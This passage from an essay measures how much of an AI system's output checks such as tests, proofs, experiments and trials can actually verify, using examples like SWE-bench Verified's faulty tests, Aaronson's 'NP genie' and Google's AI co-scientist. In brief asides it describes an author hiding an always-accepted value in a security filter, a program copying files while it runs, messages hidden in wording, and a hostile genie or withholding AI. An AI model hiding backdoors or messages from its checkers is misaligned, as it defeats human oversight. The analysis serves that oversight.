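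Random tests are unlikely to catch rare errors, however. If a program takes a 32-bit input and is wrong on only one value, 1,000 random tests have about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of finding the error. Specifying that value takes only 32 bits, so an author could hide in a security filter a number that it always lets through.

If a function takes a 32-bit input, the reader can test every input in about seven minutes at ten million per second, provided they have a trusted way to get the right answers, such as a slow but simple program. With 64-bit inputs, the same test would take about 58,000 years, so only a proof could cover every case. Even if every output is correct, the program may do other things while it runs, such as copy the user's files, so the reader needs to run it where it has no access to them.

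### Tests that misjudge solutions

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that preparation can make checking easier. Reading unfamiliar code is tedious, but someone who has written good tests can quickly judge any number of solutions. Wei also claims that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although building it takes a team years. A layperson can see whether photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, so the quick check covers only part of the request.

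Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to measure coding ability. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about one in six of the whole set.

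A test can do this by requiring something the problem never mentions, such as a particular name for a helper function. This kind of test lowers S in the count, but the bits it settles are about the name rather than whether the code works. You can then infer little about the author from a failure, and a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A remembered solution is as useful as a new one to someone who needs the bug fixed, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on new problems, because the model may have recalled the answer.

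### Questions for a genie

For plans and scientific proposals, we first need to know which answers anyone could confirm. *The NP genie*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, offers a way to sort them. It describes a genie that can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence. The evidence must make the answer clear to every competent person who knows where to look, without requiring them to trust the genie. Each answer is limited to 1,000 characters of plain English.

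One of Aaronson's questions is where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are. If a reader thinks the wreck is equally likely to be anywhere in a million square kilometres of ocean, an answer accurate to one square kilometre carries about 20 bits, and a search ship can check all of them. Aaronson notes that the genie could also say "hotter" or "colder" as people search. Twenty such hints would be enough if each halved the area.

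He also asks for the location of the Ark of the Covenant. The commenter Ernest Davis objects that people who dug up some remains would not know how to verify that these were the Ark. The reader can confirm that something is buried at the location but may not be able to confirm that it is the Ark.

Some answers take a lot of work to confirm. Aaronson would ask for a sketch of a solution to a famous mathematical problem, detailed enough for experts to fill in the rest. If they succeed, a machine can check the full proof, but the sketch may be right even if they fail, so this check can reject good answers. Davis also suggests asking for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. If a number leads into a loop that never reaches 1, readers can confirm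 this by following the steps until a value repeats. But if the values grow forever, following the steps can't prove that they do.

Users can check other answers only after the event. One commenter asks for winning lottery numbers. Another replies that nothing could convince people of the numbers before a fair draw, and the first suggests buying a ticket and waiting. Waiting is a good check when a wrong answer costs only the price of a ticket, but item 30 of Yudkowsky's list is about plans for which waiting to see the result is too dangerous.

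Aaronson eventually required anyone who proposed a question to explain how people would verify the answer if it was not obvious. This requirement excludes many of the questions that matter most. For example, the commenter Noah Stephens-Davidowitz imagines asking for a plan to solve climate change that people will expect to work. Plans that sound good differ from plans that would work, and he suspects that a hostile genie would be far more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia. He suggests also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is a bad idea. That helps only if people can tell good objections from bad ones and the genie reports them honestly.

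Some answers that users can check are still harmful. One commenter jokingly asks for the passwords to several email accounts. A reader could easily verify every bit of each password by logging in, but that wouldn't show whether they should have it.

Aaronson's genie also gives information by staying silent, because its silence means that no evidence exists. A user learns less from an AI system's silence, because the system may have failed to find the evidence or withheld it.

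### Proposals that an experiment can confirm

Scientific hypotheses are often much easier to state than to test. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a few words to propose and years to test on a large population. The proposal carries few bits, and the important one is whether the diet is good for people, which nobody can settle by reading the proposal.

In a case from 2025, the experiment had already been done. The microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London studies pieces of parasitic DNA that spread among many species of bacteria. His group knew how they spread but had not published the result. The pieces build their own shells and take tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language models that proposes hypotheses, and in about two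 days it ranked this explanation first.

Penadés learned almost nothing new about bacteria from the answer, but he learned a lot about the system. The answer was new to an outsider, and the group's experiments could confirm it at once. Its novelty is debatable, though, because the group had already reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails to spread. For an expert who had read that paper, the remaining step from stealing tails to crossing between species would carry only a few bits. Laboratory experiments can establish that the mechanism works, but they give weaker evidence about how often it operates in nature.

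A plan usually leaves many more bits unchecked. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to reduce infections. The plan consists of 20 decisions with four options each, and all combinations are equally likely, so it carries 40 new bits. The hospital can check ten conditions in advance, such as whether the plan fits the budget, the law and the number of nurses available. If each check rules out half of the plans that passed the earlier ones, the ten checks cover ten bits and leave 30. A trial on one ward could check some of those. Without a trial, 30 unchecked bits make the 2ᵏ limit on added risk too loose to help, unless harmful plans are extremely rare.

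### Estimating new bits with a language model

A language model can supply the probabilities for real outputs, which do not come with a list of equally likely candidates. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. We can estimate an output's surprisal by adding up −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, given the reader's question and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, it carries 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits.

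The model has to stand in for the reader, so if it has more information than the reader, the estimate will be too low. The model that wrote the answers may be able to predict them entirely. In Penadés's case, a model with access to the 2023 paper would give a lower figure than one without it.

The smaller factor of a 2,048-bit number is a useful test. A model that cannot factor can do little better than give each of the factor's 309 decimal digits a probability of 1/10, which adds up to about 1,026 bits. This is 13 bits more than the earlier count of 1,013 because the model spreads its probability over numbers that are not prime (9.5 bits) and numbers of the wrong size (3.5 bits). The error is small, about 1% of the total.

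Ordinary prose inflates the count much more, because people can express the same thing in many ways. Suppose the model gives the factor 83 a probability of 1/24, and there are 100 equally likely ways to phrase the answer. The surprisal of any one phrasing is then 4.6 + 6.6 = 11.2 bits, and more than half of that comes from the wording. In a longer text, nearly all of it can. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character, so a 1,000-character answer from Aaronson's genie could carry about 1,000 bits even if its content is a location that takes only 20 bits to specify.

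Adding up the probabilities of all sentences with the same meaning before taking the logarithm removes the bits that come from wording. Nobody can list all those sentences, but researchers can draw many answers from the model and group those with the same meaning, as Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues did in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and they call the entropy over the groups semantic entropy. With 1,000 samples, the method can measure surprisals up to about ten bits, because rarer answers will usually not appear in the sample. A simpler remedy is to require a fixed format, such as a bare number or a choice from a list, which also takes away the author's freedom to choose the wording.

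The same sampling can be used to estimate the checked bits, by drawing 1,000 programs from the model, running the tests on all of them, and counting how many pass. If 250 pass, the tests settle about two bits for a reader whose expectations match the model's. If none pass, the reader can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the model's programs would pass, and so that the tests settle at least 8.4 bits. Wording does not distort this estimate, because variable names and comments don't affect whether a program passes. However, the estimate does not measure the unchecked bits, and an author may hide a message in some of the choices that look like mere wording.

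The table collects the cases. The figures for the Riemann proof, the wreck and the hospital plan rest on the assumptions stated above.

| Output | New bits | What the check settles | What stays open | Does the open part matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of a 2,048-bit number | About 1,013 | All of them, with one division | Nothing about the answer | What people do with the factor can |
| Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 170 million | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | Which of many valid proofs it is | Hardly, to someone who uses only the theorem |
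| OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof | Not estimated | Only its conclusion, through a different Lean proof | Whether the written argument is right | Yes, to anyone who wants to learn the method |
| OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs | Not estimated | Whatever experts have had time to confirm | Possible errors in the reasoning | Yes |
| Short yes/no program, 1,000 tests | About 10,000 | At most about 1,000 | About 9,000 | Yes, especially if the author saw the tests |
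| The same program, all 4.3 billion inputs tested | About 10,000 | The whole function | Side effects and running time | Less, on an isolated machine |
| Location of a wreck | About 20 | All of them, with a search ship | Nothing about the location | No |
| How parasitic DNA spreads between bacteria | A few, for an expert outsider | That the mechanism works in the laboratory | How often it operates in nature | Only for some uses |
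| Hospital plan with 20 decisions | 40 | 10 | 30, until someone runs a trial | Yes |
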